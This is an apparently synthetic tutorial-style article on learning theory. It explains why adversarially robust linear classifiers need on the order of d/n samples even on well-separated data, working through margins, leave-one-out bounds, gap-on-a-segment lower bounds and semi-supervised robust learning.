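# Why robust classifiers need many samples even on well-separated data: lower-bound constructions and the role of points near the margin

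## Robust loss, margins and separated data

Adversarially robust classification, a branch of machine learning, studies classifiers that keep giving the correct label when someone changes the input slightly. In the usual example, an attacker alters every pixel of an image by an amount too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that labeled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy. A robust classifier is correct on the original input and on every input within a fixed distance of it. Learning theory studies how many labeled examples an algorithm needs to find such a classifier, and whether this is more than it needs for ordinary accuracy.

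Most of the early theory dealt with classes that overlap or lie close together, where the most accurate classifier and the most robust one can be quite different. This difference causes part of the difficulty, but it disappears when the classes lie far apart, because one classifier can then be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that common image datasets are separated in this way. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021) proved in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* that robustness can require far more examples than accuracy even when the classes are well separated. With n examples in d dimensions, the error they measure for robustness is of order d/n on some well-separated distributions, while the ordinary error is of order 1/n.

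### Standard loss and robust loss

Let D be a distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is a vector of d real numbers and the label y is +1 or −1. A classifier f assigns one of the two labels to every vector. Its standard loss is the probability that it mislabels a random example:

L(f, D) = P[ f(x) ≠ y ].

Its robust loss at radius r is the probability that some point within distance r of a random example gets a label other than the example's own:

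L_r(f, D) = P[ there is an x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r and f(x′) ≠ y ].

An example x counts toward the robust loss if f assigns a label other than x's to any point in the ball of radius r around x. The ball includes x itself, so the robust loss is never smaller than the standard loss, and the two are equal at r = 0. Zero robust loss is possible only if the balls around examples of opposite classes do not overlap, which requires the classes to be at least 2r apart.

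The distance depends on the norm. For finite p ≥ 1, the ℓ_p norm of a vector v is (|v₁|^p + … + |v_d|^p)^(1/p), and for p = ∞ it is the largest of the absolute values |vᵢ|. The ℓ₂ norm is ordinary Euclidean length. On images, an ℓ_∞ radius of r lets the adversary change every pixel by up to r at once, whereas an ℓ₂ radius limits the combined size of the changes.

Every norm has a dual. The dual of ℓ_p is ℓ_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ₂ is its own dual and the dual of ℓ_∞ is ℓ₁. The dual norm measures how far a step of limited length can raise a linear function. If w is a fixed vector and ⟨w, v⟩ is its inner product with v, then

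the maximum of ⟨w, v⟩ over all v with ‖v‖_p ≤ t equals t‖w‖_q.

Hölder's inequality limits how much a step can raise the function, and a well-chosen step reaches that limit. For p = ∞, the best step moves each coordinate i by t in the direction of the sign of wᵢ, which raises the function by t(|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

### The distance from a point to a hyperplane

A linear classifier with weight vector w and threshold b outputs +1 if ⟨w, x⟩ ≥ b and −1 otherwise, so its decision boundary is the hyperplane ⟨w, z⟩ = b. An adversary who wants to change the output for x has to move x across this hyperplane, so whether x is safe depends on the length of the shortest such move.

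Suppose x lies on the negative side, with ⟨w, x⟩ = b − s for some s > 0. A step v brings x onto the hyperplane exactly when ⟨w, v⟩ = s. A step of ℓ_p length t raises the inner product by at most t‖w‖_q, and some step of that length achieves this. The shortest sufficient step therefore has length s/‖w‖_q. The same argument works from the positive side, which gives

ℓ_p distance from x to the hyperplane = |⟨w, x⟩ − b| / ‖w‖_q.

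*Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (Mangasarian, 1997) uses a closed form of this kind, valid for any norm, to construct separating planes. For w = (3, 4), b = 0 and x = (3, 4), the offset ⟨w, x⟩ − b is 25, so the distance from x to the plane is 25/5 = 5 in the Euclidean norm and 25/7, about 3.6, in the ℓ_∞ norm. The two distances can differ much more in high dimension, because small changes to many coordinates add up. If all d entries of w equal 1, then ‖w‖₂ = √d and ‖w‖₁ = d, so the ℓ_∞ distance is smaller than the Euclidean one by a factor of √d.

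This formula lets us compute the robust loss of a linear classifier without searching over x′. Apart from ties on the boundary, an example is safe exactly when y(⟨w, x⟩ − b) > r‖w‖_q.

### Margin, aspect ratio and a picture

A distribution is linearly separable if some linear classifier has zero standard loss, and linearly r-separable if some linear classifier has zero robust loss at radius r. The margin γ of a separable distribution is the largest Euclidean distance that a separating hyperplane can keep from all the data. The margin is Euclidean even when the adversary uses another norm, because the number of examples standard learning needs depends on the Euclidean margin relative to the spread of the data. The aspect ratio ρ is the Euclidean diameter of the data divided by γ.

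In an example in the plane, each of two classes fills a square. The negative class spans −5 to −1 horizontally, the positive class spans 1 to 5, and both span −2 to 2 vertically. The gap between them is two units wide. The margin is 1, the diameter is √116, and the aspect ratio is about 10.8.

If a Euclidean adversary can move each point by up to r = 1, the vertical line down the middle of the strip is the only line with zero robust loss. Many other lines have zero standard loss. For example, the line from (−0.9, −2) to (0.9, 2) separates the squares without error but passes within a tenth of a unit of two corners. If the examples are uniform over the squares, about 7 percent of them lie within distance 1 of this line, so its robust loss is about 0.07. The points near the margin are those along the two facing edges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a similar drawing to explain their lower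 bound.

The robust margin is the margin left after expanding every data point into a ball of radius r. In this picture it is zero because the balls from the two sides touch. If the squares were further apart and r stayed at 1, the robust margin would be positive and a range of lines would be robust.

### Learners, sample complexity and VC dimension

A learner receives n independent examples from D and outputs a classifier. The learner's expected loss is the classifier's loss averaged over the random draw of the sample. The sample complexity at level ε is the smallest n for which the expected loss is at most ε. An expected loss of order 1/n corresponds to about 1/ε examples, and one of order d/n to about d/ε. Many papers instead use a guarantee that the loss is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

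A hypothesis class is a set of classifiers, such as all linear classifiers. A proper learner must output a classifier from the class, while an improper learner may output any classifier. Empirical risk minimization is a proper learner that chooses a classifier from the class with the fewest errors on the training sample. Robust empirical risk minimization instead chooses one with the smallest robust loss on that sample.

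The maximum-margin classifier, or hard-margin support vector machine, is the linear classifier whose hyperplane is as far as possible, in Euclidean distance, from the nearest training points. If the adversary's perturbations are also measured in Euclidean distance and the data are linearly r-separable, this hyperplane is at least r from every training point, so (ties aside) it minimizes the robust loss on the sample. It may not do so if the perturbations are measured in another norm.

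The strength of a lower bound depends on whether it covers improper learners or only proper ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues state their theorem for every learning algorithm, but their proof assumes the algorithm returns a linear classifier.

The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Linear classifiers in the plane can label the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they cannot label any set of four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. In d dimensions it is d + 1. A finite VC dimension guarantees that, with enough examples, the training error of every member of the class is close to its true error. For linear classifiers that make no errors on n training examples, the guarantee is that the standard loss is at most of order d ln(n/d)/n. Kontorovich and Larsen (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Understanding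 of Uniform Convergence for Halfspaces*, proved that this bound cannot be improved for d ≥ 2. On some distributions, with a probability that does not shrink as n grows, some linear classifier fits the whole sample but has a loss of that order.

*Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) showed that choosing the maximum-margin classifier among those that fit the sample removes the logarithm, giving an error of order d/n. The error still depends on the dimension d, and the same holds for robustness. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal showed in 2018 that the robust version of the VC dimension of linear classifiers is also d + 1, so comparing VC dimensions shows no difference between learning to be accurate and learning to be robust. A difference can appear only on a narrower set of distributions where one of the two tasks is easier, such as those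 with a large margin, which makes accuracy easier.

### Why the dimension drops out for standard loss

If a distribution has aspect ratio ρ, the maximum-margin classifier trained on n examples has expected standard loss O(ρ²/n). Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved a bound of this form in 1974. The proof leaves out one example at a time. *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization* (Raginsky and Recht, 2026) gives a short version for hyperplanes through the origin.

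If we draw n + 1 examples independently from the same distribution, train on n of them and test on the remaining one, the expected loss is the same whichever example we test on. The expected loss after n training examples therefore equals the expected fraction of the n + 1 examples that get a wrong label from the classifier trained on the other n. We then only need to count these mistakes for a fixed set of points.

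The maximum-margin classifier on the full set uses the shortest vector w that satisfies yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 for every example i. Its margin on the set is 1/‖w‖, so the shortest vector gives the widest margin. By the duality theory of convex optimization, w is a weighted sum of the examples,

w = α₁y₁x₁ + … + αₙ₊₁yₙ₊₁xₙ₊₁,

with weights αᵢ ≥ 0 whose total is exactly ‖w‖². The examples with positive weight are the support vectors. Leaving out any other example does not change w, and w labels that example correctly, so all mistakes fall on support vectors. Mohri, in *Foundations of Machine Learning*, derives from this that the expected loss is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by n + 1. That number can grow with the dimension, however, so the proof has to look at the weights.

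Let u be the solution without example i, and let m = 1 − yᵢ⟨u, xᵢ⟩ be the amount by which u misses the constraint of that example. If u mislabels xᵢ, then m ≥ 1. Putting the example back raises the squared length of the solution, and two estimates limit the rise:

- To meet the constraint again, the solution has to move by at least m/‖xᵢ‖. Since u was the shortest vector allowed before, the squared length grows by at least m²/‖xᵢ‖².
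- Deleting the term αᵢyᵢxᵢ from the sum for w gives a valid set of weights for the smaller problem. By duality, the squared length can then have grown by at most αᵢ²‖xᵢ‖².

Together they give m ≤ αᵢ‖xᵢ‖². If R is the largest length of any data point, every mistake requires a weight αᵢ of at least 1/R². The total weight is ‖w‖², which is at most 1/γ², so there can be at most R²/γ² mistakes. The expected standard loss is therefore at most R²/(γ²(n + 1)).

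This argument uses only lengths and inner products, so it does not depend on the number of coordinates and holds even in infinitely many dimensions. For classifiers with a free threshold, Monfrini and Guermeur (2008), in *A Quadratic Loss Multi-Class SVM*, state the matching bound of at most Δ²/γ² mistakes, where Δ is the diameter of the smallest sphere around the support vectors. Since Δ is at most √2 times the diameter of the data, this gives the bound in terms of ρ².

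For data on the unit sphere, Hanneke and Kontorovich (2020), in *Stable Sample Compression Schemes*, cite a lower bound of order min{d, 1/γ²}/n on the expected loss of any learning algorithm, so no learner can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in general. They also prove that the maximum-margin classifier achieves the same rate with high probability, without an extra logarithmic factor, which settled a question open since 1974.

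*Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces* (Larsen and Schalburg, 2025) sharpens a related bound that covers every linear classifier with a large margin on the sample, including those that miss the margin on some training points. For data in the unit ball and a classifier that achieves the margin on every training point, the new bound is of order ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n), plus a term for the failure probability. It matches a lower bound from 2020 up to a constant. The logarithmic factor comes from covering all large-margin classifiers at once. The 1974 rate still holds for the maximum-margin classifier itself, and Raginsky and Recht add a proof that uses no probability until the last step.

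All of these results concern standard loss. The leave-one-out count gives a weaker bound for robust loss, even with a Euclidean adversary. A left-out example that u labels correctly but not robustly satisfies only yᵢ⟨u, xᵢ⟩ ≤ r‖u‖, and ‖u‖ can be as large as 1/γ, so the guaranteed value of m falls from 1 to 1 − r/γ. When r equals the margin γ, the guaranteed value is zero, so a robust mistake may need almost no weight and the limit on the total weight no longer limits the number of mistakes.

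### Lower bounds that hold for every learner

A broken proof of an upper bound does not show that robust learning is hard. For that one needs a lower bound: for every learner and every n, some distribution in a given family on which the expected loss is large. Nobody can go through all algorithms one by one, so the proofs choose the distribution at random. Let Π be a probability distribution over the family, the prior, and consider the following experiment:

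1. Draw a distribution D from Π.
2. Draw a sample S of n examples from D.
3. Run the learner A on S to obtain a classifier A_S.
4. Compute the loss of A_S on D.

If the average result of this experiment is at least some value, then at least one D in the family gives the learner an expected loss of at least that value. The useful step is to exchange the order of the two averages:

E over D of E over S of L_r(A_S, D) = E over S of E over D given S of L_r(A_S, D).

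On the right-hand side, the sample S comes first, and D then follows its posterior distribution given S. Inside the inner average S is fixed, so A_S is a single classifier, and how the algorithm chose it doesn't matter. It is therefore enough to show that no fixed classifier does well on average over this posterior.

The classical lower bound for standard loss uses d + 1 points that linear classifiers can label in every possible way. For n ≥ d, d of the points have probability 1/n each, and the last one has the remaining probability. The prior labels each of the d rare points by a separate fair coin flip. For n ≥ 2, a sample of n points misses any given rare point with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is at least 1/4. The posterior for a missed point's label is still a fair coin, so every fixed classifier mislabels it with probability 1/2. The expected standard loss is therefore at least d ×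 (1/n) × (1/4) × (1/2) = d/(8n), for both proper and improper learners. The hard distribution changes with n, so the result does not imply that any one distribution stays hard as the sample grows.

This construction does not contradict the maximum-margin bound, because its points cannot keep a large margin in high dimension. If hyperplanes through the origin can label k points in a ball of radius R in every possible way with margin γ, then k is at most R²/γ². A constant aspect ratio therefore rules out having many points with unpredictable labels, so a lower bound for robust loss on well-separated data needs another source of uncertainty. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make the position of the gap uncertain, using a prior that shifts where the negative data end and the positive data begin while the aspect ratio stays bounded.

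## One segment with a gap: why robust loss needs points near the margin

Even on a line, a gap in an unknown place makes robust learning harder. Suppose the inputs lie on a segment from 0 to L. A gap of width 2r, centered at a, separates negative examples on its left from positive examples on its right. The data are uniform on the rest of the segment, so an interval of length t outside the gap has probability t/(L − 2r). The learner knows L, r and the shape of the distribution, but not a.

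A threshold classifier outputs −1 below some number b and +1 from b upward. Its standard loss is zero for every b inside the gap. For the robust loss, suppose that b lies a little to the left of a. An adversary can push a negative example x up to x + r, which reaches the threshold if x ≥ b − r. The negative data end at a − r, so the examples between b − r and a − r fail, and they cover a length of a − b. No positive example fails, because all of them lie beyond a + r and cannot get down to b. The case b > a is symmetric, so for b between r and L − r

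L_r(b) = |a − b| / (L − 2r).

Only the threshold b = a has zero robust loss. Suppose L = 4.5 and r = 1, the proportions that the construction of Bhattacharjee and colleagues has in one dimension, and a = 2. The negative data then fill the interval from 0 to 1, and the positive data fill the interval from 3 to 4.5. The threshold b = 1.2 makes no errors on unperturbed data, but its robust loss is 0.8/2.5, or 32 percent.

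### How well a sample locates the gap

Let x⁻ be the largest negative example in the sample and x⁺ the smallest positive one. If one side has produced no example, use the end of the segment instead. A value of a fits the sample exactly when the gap around it contains no example, that is, when

x⁻ + r < a < x⁺ − r.

Every a in this window gives the sample the same likelihood, (1/(L − 2r))ⁿ, because the density outside the gap is the same wherever the gap is. If the prior for a is uniform between r and L − r, the posterior is uniform on the window. The other examples do not affect the posterior, so statisticians call x⁻ and x⁺ sufficient for a. *The Convolution Theorem of Hajek and Le Cam* (2013) gives the same result for the two endpoints of a uniform distribution. For smooth densities that jump at the edge, the extreme observations are still sufficient in the limit of large samples.

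We can find the expected width of the window by removing the gap and joining the two remaining parts of the segment at a seam. The n examples and the seam are then n + 1 independent uniform points on a segment of length L − 2r. They divide it into n + 2 pieces, which by symmetry all have the same expected length. The window consists of the two pieces next to the seam, so its expected width is 2(L − 2r)/(n + 2), or about 2(L − 2r)/n.

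The best guess for a is the midpoint of the window, which is also the midpoint between x⁻ and x⁺ and hence the maximum-margin classifier. If a is uniform on a window of width w, its average distance from the midpoint is w/4. Dividing by L − 2r and averaging over samples gives an expected robust loss of

1/(2(n + 2)), or about 1/(2n).

With L = 4.5, r = 1 and n = 100, the window is on average 0.05 wide and the expected robust loss is about 0.5 percent. For example, if a = 2 and the nearest examples are at 0.97 and 3.04, the window runs from 1.97 to 2.04, and its midpoint, 2.005, has a robust loss of 0.2 percent. The loss varies a good deal from sample to sample. Away from the ends of the segment, the loss exceeds ε with probability (1 − 2ε)ⁿ, so about 13 percent of samples of size 100 give a robust loss above 1 percent.

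The standard loss, by contrast, is nearly always zero once the learner has seen examples from both sides. The midpoint between a negative and a positive example lies in the gap whenever the two are less than 4r apart, which covers almost every pair when L = 4.5 and r = 1. With ten examples, the probability of a window wide enough for an error is below one in a million, and it falls exponentially in n. The general guarantee for the maximum-margin classifier, of order ρ²/n, is very loose here.

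A learner cannot reduce its average robust loss by using a more complicated classifier than a threshold. Let c be any point in the window. If the gap's center a lies to the right of c, then c − r is in the negative data, and if a lies to the left of c, then c + r is in the positive data. An adversary can move either of these points to c, so any label f(c) is wrong in one of the two cases. The best choice at each c is the label that is correct for the more probable side, and these choices together form the threshold at the midpoint. The smallest average robust loss is therefore 1/(2(n + 2)) for improper learners too.

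### Two distributions that fit the same sample

The uniform density made the posterior easy to compute, but a lower bound of order 1/n holds without it. Let D be any distribution on the line with a gap from a − r to a + r, with negative data on the left and positive data on the right. Consider a strip at the right-hand end of the negative data that has probability ε. Let D′ be the distribution obtained by moving everything in the strip a distance of 2r to the right, across the gap, and changing its label to +1. The gap in D′ also has width 2r, but its center is further left by the width of the strip.

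The two distributions agree everywhere outside the strip and its copy. If a sample from D contains no point of the strip, it has the same likelihood under D′, so the learner returns the same classifier for both distributions. Each point x in the strip is a negative example under D, and x + 2r is a positive example under D′. An adversary can move both to x + r. The classifier gives x + r only one label, which is wrong for one of the two examples, so its robust losses on D and D′ add up to at least ε.

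A sample of n examples from D misses the strip with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Averaged over D and D′, the expected robust loss is therefore at least

½ ε (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 1/n and n ≥ 2, the factor (1 − ε)ⁿ is again at least 1/4, which gives a lower bound of 1/(8n). To reach a robust loss well below ε, a learner needs at least on the order of 1/ε examples, because a smaller sample will often contain none from the strip, and no number of examples from elsewhere can replace them. The standard loss does not have this problem, because the gaps of D and D′ overlap as long as the strip is narrower than 2r, and any threshold in the overlap is accurate for both.

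The same construction works in d dimensions if the strip is a thin slab along one side of the gap and the mass moves across by the shortest route. Alone, it still gives only 1/n. The factor d in the result of Bhattacharjee and colleagues comes from having to find many gap positions at once.

### Data that thin out toward the edge

The robust loss depends on how much probability lies between the true edge of the gap and the learner's estimate of it. The expected size of that probability is about the same for every continuous density. So when few examples lie near the gap, the learner locates the edge less precisely, but its expected robust loss is about the same.

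Let G(t) be the probability of drawing a negative example within distance t of the edge, and let T be the distance from the edge to the nearest negative example in the sample. G(T) is then the probability of the unsampled stretch next to the edge. It exceeds u only if all n examples fall outside a region of probability u, which happens with probability (1 − u)ⁿ. The expected value of G(T) is therefore at most 1/(n + 1), whatever the shape of G. The same holds on the positive side. Any threshold in the window fails only on examples from one of the two unsampled stretches, so its expected robust loss is at most 2/(n + 1). Together with the lower bound from the strip, this shows that the rate is 1/n.

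The position error does depend on the density. *Frontier estimation and extreme value theory* (2010), which studies how to estimate the upper edge of a data set, considers tails in which G(t) is proportional to t^ρ near the edge. (The exponent ρ is unrelated to the aspect ratio.) The distance that contains a fraction k/n of the probability is then proportional to (k/n)^(1/ρ). A uniform density has ρ = 1, and a density that falls linearly to zero at the edge has ρ = 2.

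For example, let each class have probability 1/2 and fill a stretch of length 1.25. With 100 examples, the missed stretch has a probability of about 1/101. Its length is about 0.025 under the uniform density and about 0.18, seven times as much, under the density that falls linearly to zero. Multiplying the sample size by 100 divides the probability of the missed stretch by 100 under both densities, but it divides the length by 100 under the uniform density and by only 10 under the other.

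The pattern would not hold if each edge of the gap were a single point with positive probability. Every strip next to the gap would have at least that probability, so the chance of missing the edge would fall exponentially in n.

### Accurate hypotheses and robust hypotheses

Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the difference between the two tasks in a way that applies to any hypothesis class H. For a distribution D and a tolerance α, they compare the set of accurate hypotheses with the set of robust ones:

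H_{D,α} = { h in H : L(h, D) ≤ α } and H^r_{D,α} = { h in H : L_r(h, D) ≤ α }.

The robust set is always contained in the accurate set. For small α on the segment, both are intervals of thresholds around a. The accurate interval has length 2r + 2α(L − 2r) and the robust one has length 2α(L − 2r). With L = 4.5, r = 1 and α = 0.005, these lengths are 2.025 and 0.025. As α goes to zero, the accurate interval shrinks to the gap and the robust one shrinks to the point a.

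For the argument to carry over to another class, they would require two properties:

- For small α, the robust set must be much smaller than the accurate set.
- The class must have some geometric structure that lets a learner find an accurate hypothesis with few examples. For linear classifiers, a small aspect ratio provides this.

They offer these as requirements for an extension and do not prove them sufficient. The requirements are not sufficient, because both sets belong to a single distribution. A learner that knew a could output the robust threshold without seeing any data, even though the two intervals on the segment would have the same lengths as before. The robust set is hard to find because it moves when the distribution changes in a way that a sample is unlikely to show. For example, two gaps of width 2 whose centers are 0.05 apart share accurate thresholds over a length of 1.95,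 but their robust intervals at α = 0.005 do not overlap. A lower bound requires a family of distributions that contains such pairs.

Kernel classifiers apply a linear classifier after a fixed nonlinear map of the inputs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues consider them the most natural extension, but left the lower bound for this class open because the effect of the radius r near the margin is much less regular after the map.

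### How exact the separation has to be

The calculation assumed a gap exactly 2r wide. Suppose instead that the gap is 2(r + s) wide and the data still cover a length of 2.5. Every threshold within s of the center then has zero robust loss. The midpoint between x⁻ and x⁺ falls outside this range only if one of the two examples is more than 2s further from its edge of the gap than the other. For a gap away from the ends of the segment, this happens with probability (1 − 2s/2.5)ⁿ, which is about 1 in 4,000 when s = 0.1 and n = 100. A modest amount of slack between margin and radius therefore removes the 1/n rate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues accordingly point out that their lower bound concerns distributions whose robust margin is zero.

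The separation does not have to be exact, however. With s = 0.001 and 100 examples, the midpoint still misses the range in 92 percent of samples. Slack begins to help when it is comparable to the typical distance between neighboring examples, which is 0.025 here. For any fixed positive slack, the robust loss eventually falls exponentially as n grows, but a lower bound for a given n can use a distribution whose slack is too small to matter at that n.

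If the gap is narrower than 2r, say 2(r − s) wide, no threshold has zero robust loss. With uniform data, every threshold within s of the center has the same minimal loss, because moving the threshold within this range adds as many failures in one class as it removes in the other. So in the uniform example, only a gap of exactly 2r has a single best threshold. If the two classes have different densities at their edges, a narrow gap again has a single best threshold, which the learner has to find.

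The other assumption is that only points near the gap carry information about its position. This holds on the segment because the outer ends stay at 0 and L when the gap moves. If instead each class had a known length and both classes moved together with a, an example near the outer end of a class would limit the possible values of a as much as one near the gap. The window would be half as wide on average, the best expected robust loss would fall to about 1/(4n), and a learner could locate the gap from a sample with no points near it. The segments in the d-dimensional construction have fixed outer ends, which prevents this. Prior knowledge can weaken the bound even more. If a could take only a few widely spaced values, a moderate sample would rule out all but one of them and the robust loss would usually be zero.

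### Labels or positions

The learner on the segment lacks the positions of points close to the edges, but it needs at most one label. Suppose it receives 100 unlabeled examples, with L = 4.5 and r = 1. The largest empty interval between neighboring points is then almost certainly the one around the gap, because any other empty interval of length 2 would require all the examples to fall in the remaining half unit of data. The learner can therefore read off x⁻ and x⁺, which give the same window as before and again an expected robust loss of about 0.5 percent. It needs one label to learn which side is negative, or none if it already knows.

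This matters in practice because labeling often accounts for much of the cost of data. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives this as a reason for studying semi-supervised learners, which also receive unlabeled examples. In standard learning, unlabeled data help much less with thresholds on a line. The survey *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) reports a proof that unlabeled data reduce the worst-case sample complexity by at most a constant factor when the distribution is smooth and some threshold fits the labels perfectly. In that worst case, the labels change in the middle of the data, where there is no gap to mark the place.

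How far this advantage extends beyond one segment depends on what a learner can do with knowledge of the inputs alone. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) studied robust learning with a known input distribution, and left open when a finite unlabeled sample could replace that knowledge. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) gave a general answer for the case where some hypothesis in the class has zero robust loss.

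If a learner knows exactly where the data can lie, it can discard every hypothesis that changes its label within distance r of a possible data point, since the robust hypothesis never does this. Among the remaining hypotheses, small standard loss implies small robust loss. On the segment, only the threshold at a remains.

To count the labels this learner needs, Attias and colleagues use a variant of the VC dimension, VC_U. It is the largest number of points for which the class can realize every labeling while giving each point's whole ball the same label. VC_U is never larger than the VC dimension and can be far smaller. With the possible data points known, the number of labels needed for a robust loss of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, is of order

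(VC_U + ln(1/δ))/ε.

If the learner has only a finite unlabeled sample, their algorithm proceeds in three steps:

1. Use the labeled examples to learn a classifier h₁ with small standard loss. In this step, a hypothesis counts as wrong at any point where it is not constant on the ball of radius r.
2. Label the unlabeled examples with h₁.
3. Run a supervised robust learner on these examples and return its classifier h₂.

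The classifier h₁ may have a large robust loss, but it labels most of the unlabeled points correctly. The robust hypothesis therefore has a small robust loss on the newly labeled data, and the learner in the third step finds a classifier that does nearly as well. The first step needs VC_U/ε labels, up to logarithmic factors. The third step needs as many unlabeled examples as a supervised method would need labeled ones, so the total amount of data does not fall.

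A lower bound shows that the learner still needs the positions of points. Unless it has unlimited unlabeled data, it needs a total of at least order RS_U/ε labeled and unlabeled examples, where RS_U is the robust shattering dimension. This dimension counts pairs of points whose balls overlap, such as c − r and c + r on the segment. For every choice of one point from each pair, the class must contain a hypothesis that gives each chosen point's whole ball the label assigned to that point. RS_U lies between VC_U and the VC dimension, and for some classes VC_U is zero while RS_U is infinite. Attias and colleagues contrast this with standard learning, where they say no comparable saving in labels exists. That contrast holds only when the VC dimension is finite, because the 2019 survey describes classes of infinite VC dimension that only a semi-supervised learner can learn.

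For thresholds on a line, all three dimensions equal 1, so the theorem gives a label count on the order of 1/ε, while the segment needed at most one label. The theorem has to cover every separated distribution, including those with several gaps wider than 2r. Unlabeled points do not show which gap divides the classes. If a rare cluster lies between two of these gaps, the learner may need about 1/ε labels before it gets one from that cluster.

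For linear classifiers, the saving in labels can be large. Attias and colleagues give VC_U as 1/r² on the unit ball with a Euclidean adversary, whereas the VC dimension is d + 1. The bound on the number of labels needed for robust learning therefore does not grow with d, even when the margin is exactly r. Only the number of unlabeled examples can grow with d. *Out-Of-Domain Unlabeled Data Improves Generalization* (2023) lists three papers from 2019 that had already found a benefit from unlabeled data in a Gaussian model. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) uses a simpler learner in the third step but requires some slack in the radius. Its unlabeled sample size is of order d/ε² times the VC dimension, up to logarithmic factors.

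Most of the saving in labels disappears if no hypothesis in the class is perfectly robust. Let η be the smallest robust loss in the class. The algorithm of Attias and colleagues guarantees a robust loss of 3η + ε with a number of labels that depends on VC_U. A learner needs at least on the order of RS_U/ε² labels to guarantee η + ε, even if it knows the input distribution exactly. Attias and colleagues also show that, for some classes, a learner with only about VC_U labels cannot get its robust loss much below 1.5η. The best achievable factor between 1.5 and 3 remains an open question.

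## Many parallel segments: a robust loss of order d/n

A hyperplane in d dimensions can cross d parallel segments at d separately chosen points. If each segment has a gap in an unknown place, a robust linear classifier has to pass through the middle of every gap. Examples on one segment do not help locate the gap on another. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, the preprint of their 2021 paper, use this arrangement to prove a lower bound of order d/n on the robust loss.

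With one segment, n examples leave an expected robust loss of about 1/(2n). With d equal segments, each receives about n/d examples, so the expected loss on each segment, and therefore the average over all of them, is about d/(2n). To turn this estimate into a proof, we have to show that a single hyperplane can be exactly robust on every segment, that the gaps give no information about one another, and that the margin stays large as d grows.

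### The segments and their gaps

Fix a radius r and an ℓ_p norm with p > 1, and let ℓ_q be the dual norm. Let e_i be the vector with a 1 in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere, and set

R = 4.5 r d^(1/q) / √d, v_i = R e_i, u = (R/√d)(1, 1, …, 1).

Segment i runs from v_i to v_i + u, where u has Euclidean length R and, for every p, length 4.5r in the adversary's norm. All the segments start on one plane perpendicular to u, and any two are R√2 apart. In the Euclidean case R is 4.5r. For an ℓ_∞ adversary R is 4.5r√d, because a step that changes all d coordinates by the same amount is √d times as long in the Euclidean norm as in the ℓ_∞ norm.

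A vector a = (a₁, …, a_d) with entries close to ½ gives the positions of the gaps. The gap on segment i is centered at v_i + a_i u and extends a fraction λ_a of the segment's length to either side. The points v_i + xu with x below a_i − λ_a are negative, and those with x above a_i + λ_a are positive. The distribution D_a is uniform over these 2d pieces, so each piece's probability is proportional to its length.

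### The hyperplane through the gap centers

The d gap centers determine one hyperplane, and λ_a has to be the value that puts all the data at least r away from it, with nothing to spare. Let ā be the average of the a_i and define a vector c with entries

c_i = 1/√d + ā − a_i.

The hyperplane is ⟨c, z⟩ = R(1/√d + ā). (The weight vector w^a in the appendix is c divided by the right-hand side, so that the threshold becomes 1.) To check that it passes through the centers, note that the entries of c add up to √d. This gives ⟨c, u⟩ = R, while ⟨c, v_i⟩ = Rc_i, so

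⟨c, v_i + a_i u⟩ = R(c_i + a_i) = R(1/√d + ā).

If we step back from a center by su, the inner product falls by sR. By the formula for the distance to a hyperplane, the new point is at an ℓ_p distance of sR/‖c‖_q. This distance equals r when s = r‖c‖_q/R, so we set

λ_a = r‖c‖_q / R.

The data on every segment then end at distance r from the hyperplane. The classifier has zero robust loss at radius r, but not at any larger radius.

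In the Euclidean case, the squared length of c is 1 + V, where V is the sum of the squares (a_i − ā)², so each gap is 2r√(1 + V) long. If all the a_i are equal, the hyperplane is perpendicular to the segments and the gaps are 2r long. Otherwise, the hyperplane is tilted, and the gaps must be slightly longer to keep the data at a perpendicular distance of r from it.

For example, let d = 4, r = 1 and a = (0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5). Then R = 4.5, u = (2.25, 2.25, 2.25, 2.25) and c = (0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5), and the hyperplane is ⟨c, z⟩ = 4.5. The center of the second gap is (1.35, 5.85, 1.35, 1.35). Its inner product with c is 0.675 + 2.34 + 0.81 + 0.675 = 4.5, so it lies on the hyperplane. Here V = 0.02, so the gaps are about 2.02 long and each segment has data along about 2.48 units of its length. These are almost the proportions of the single segment of length 4.5.

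### Why the positions move in triples

The simplest prior would draw every a_i independently. In the Euclidean case, however, changing one a_i changes V and therefore the width of all d gaps. The density at each data point is 1/(d(1 − 2λ_a)R), which rises as the gaps widen, and the likelihood of a sample is the nth power of this density. The posterior would therefore give more weight to uneven positions, and an example close to one gap would carry information about the others.

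Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid this by letting the gaps move in groups of three. They take d to be a multiple of 3 and draw t₁, …, t_{d/3} independently and uniformly from the interval [0, Δ/3], where Δ is a small number that depends on d and on the norm. For each i up to d/3 they set

a_i = ½ + t_i

a_{i+d/3} = ½ + 2Δ/3 − g₁(t_i)

a_{i+2d/3} = ½ − 2Δ/3 − g₂(t_i).

As t_i grows, one gap moves toward the positive end of its segment and its two partners move toward the negative end. The functions g₁ and g₂ determine how far each partner moves. Because g₁(t) + g₂(t) = t, the average position stays at ½, and the split between g₁ and g₂ keeps ‖c‖_q constant as well.

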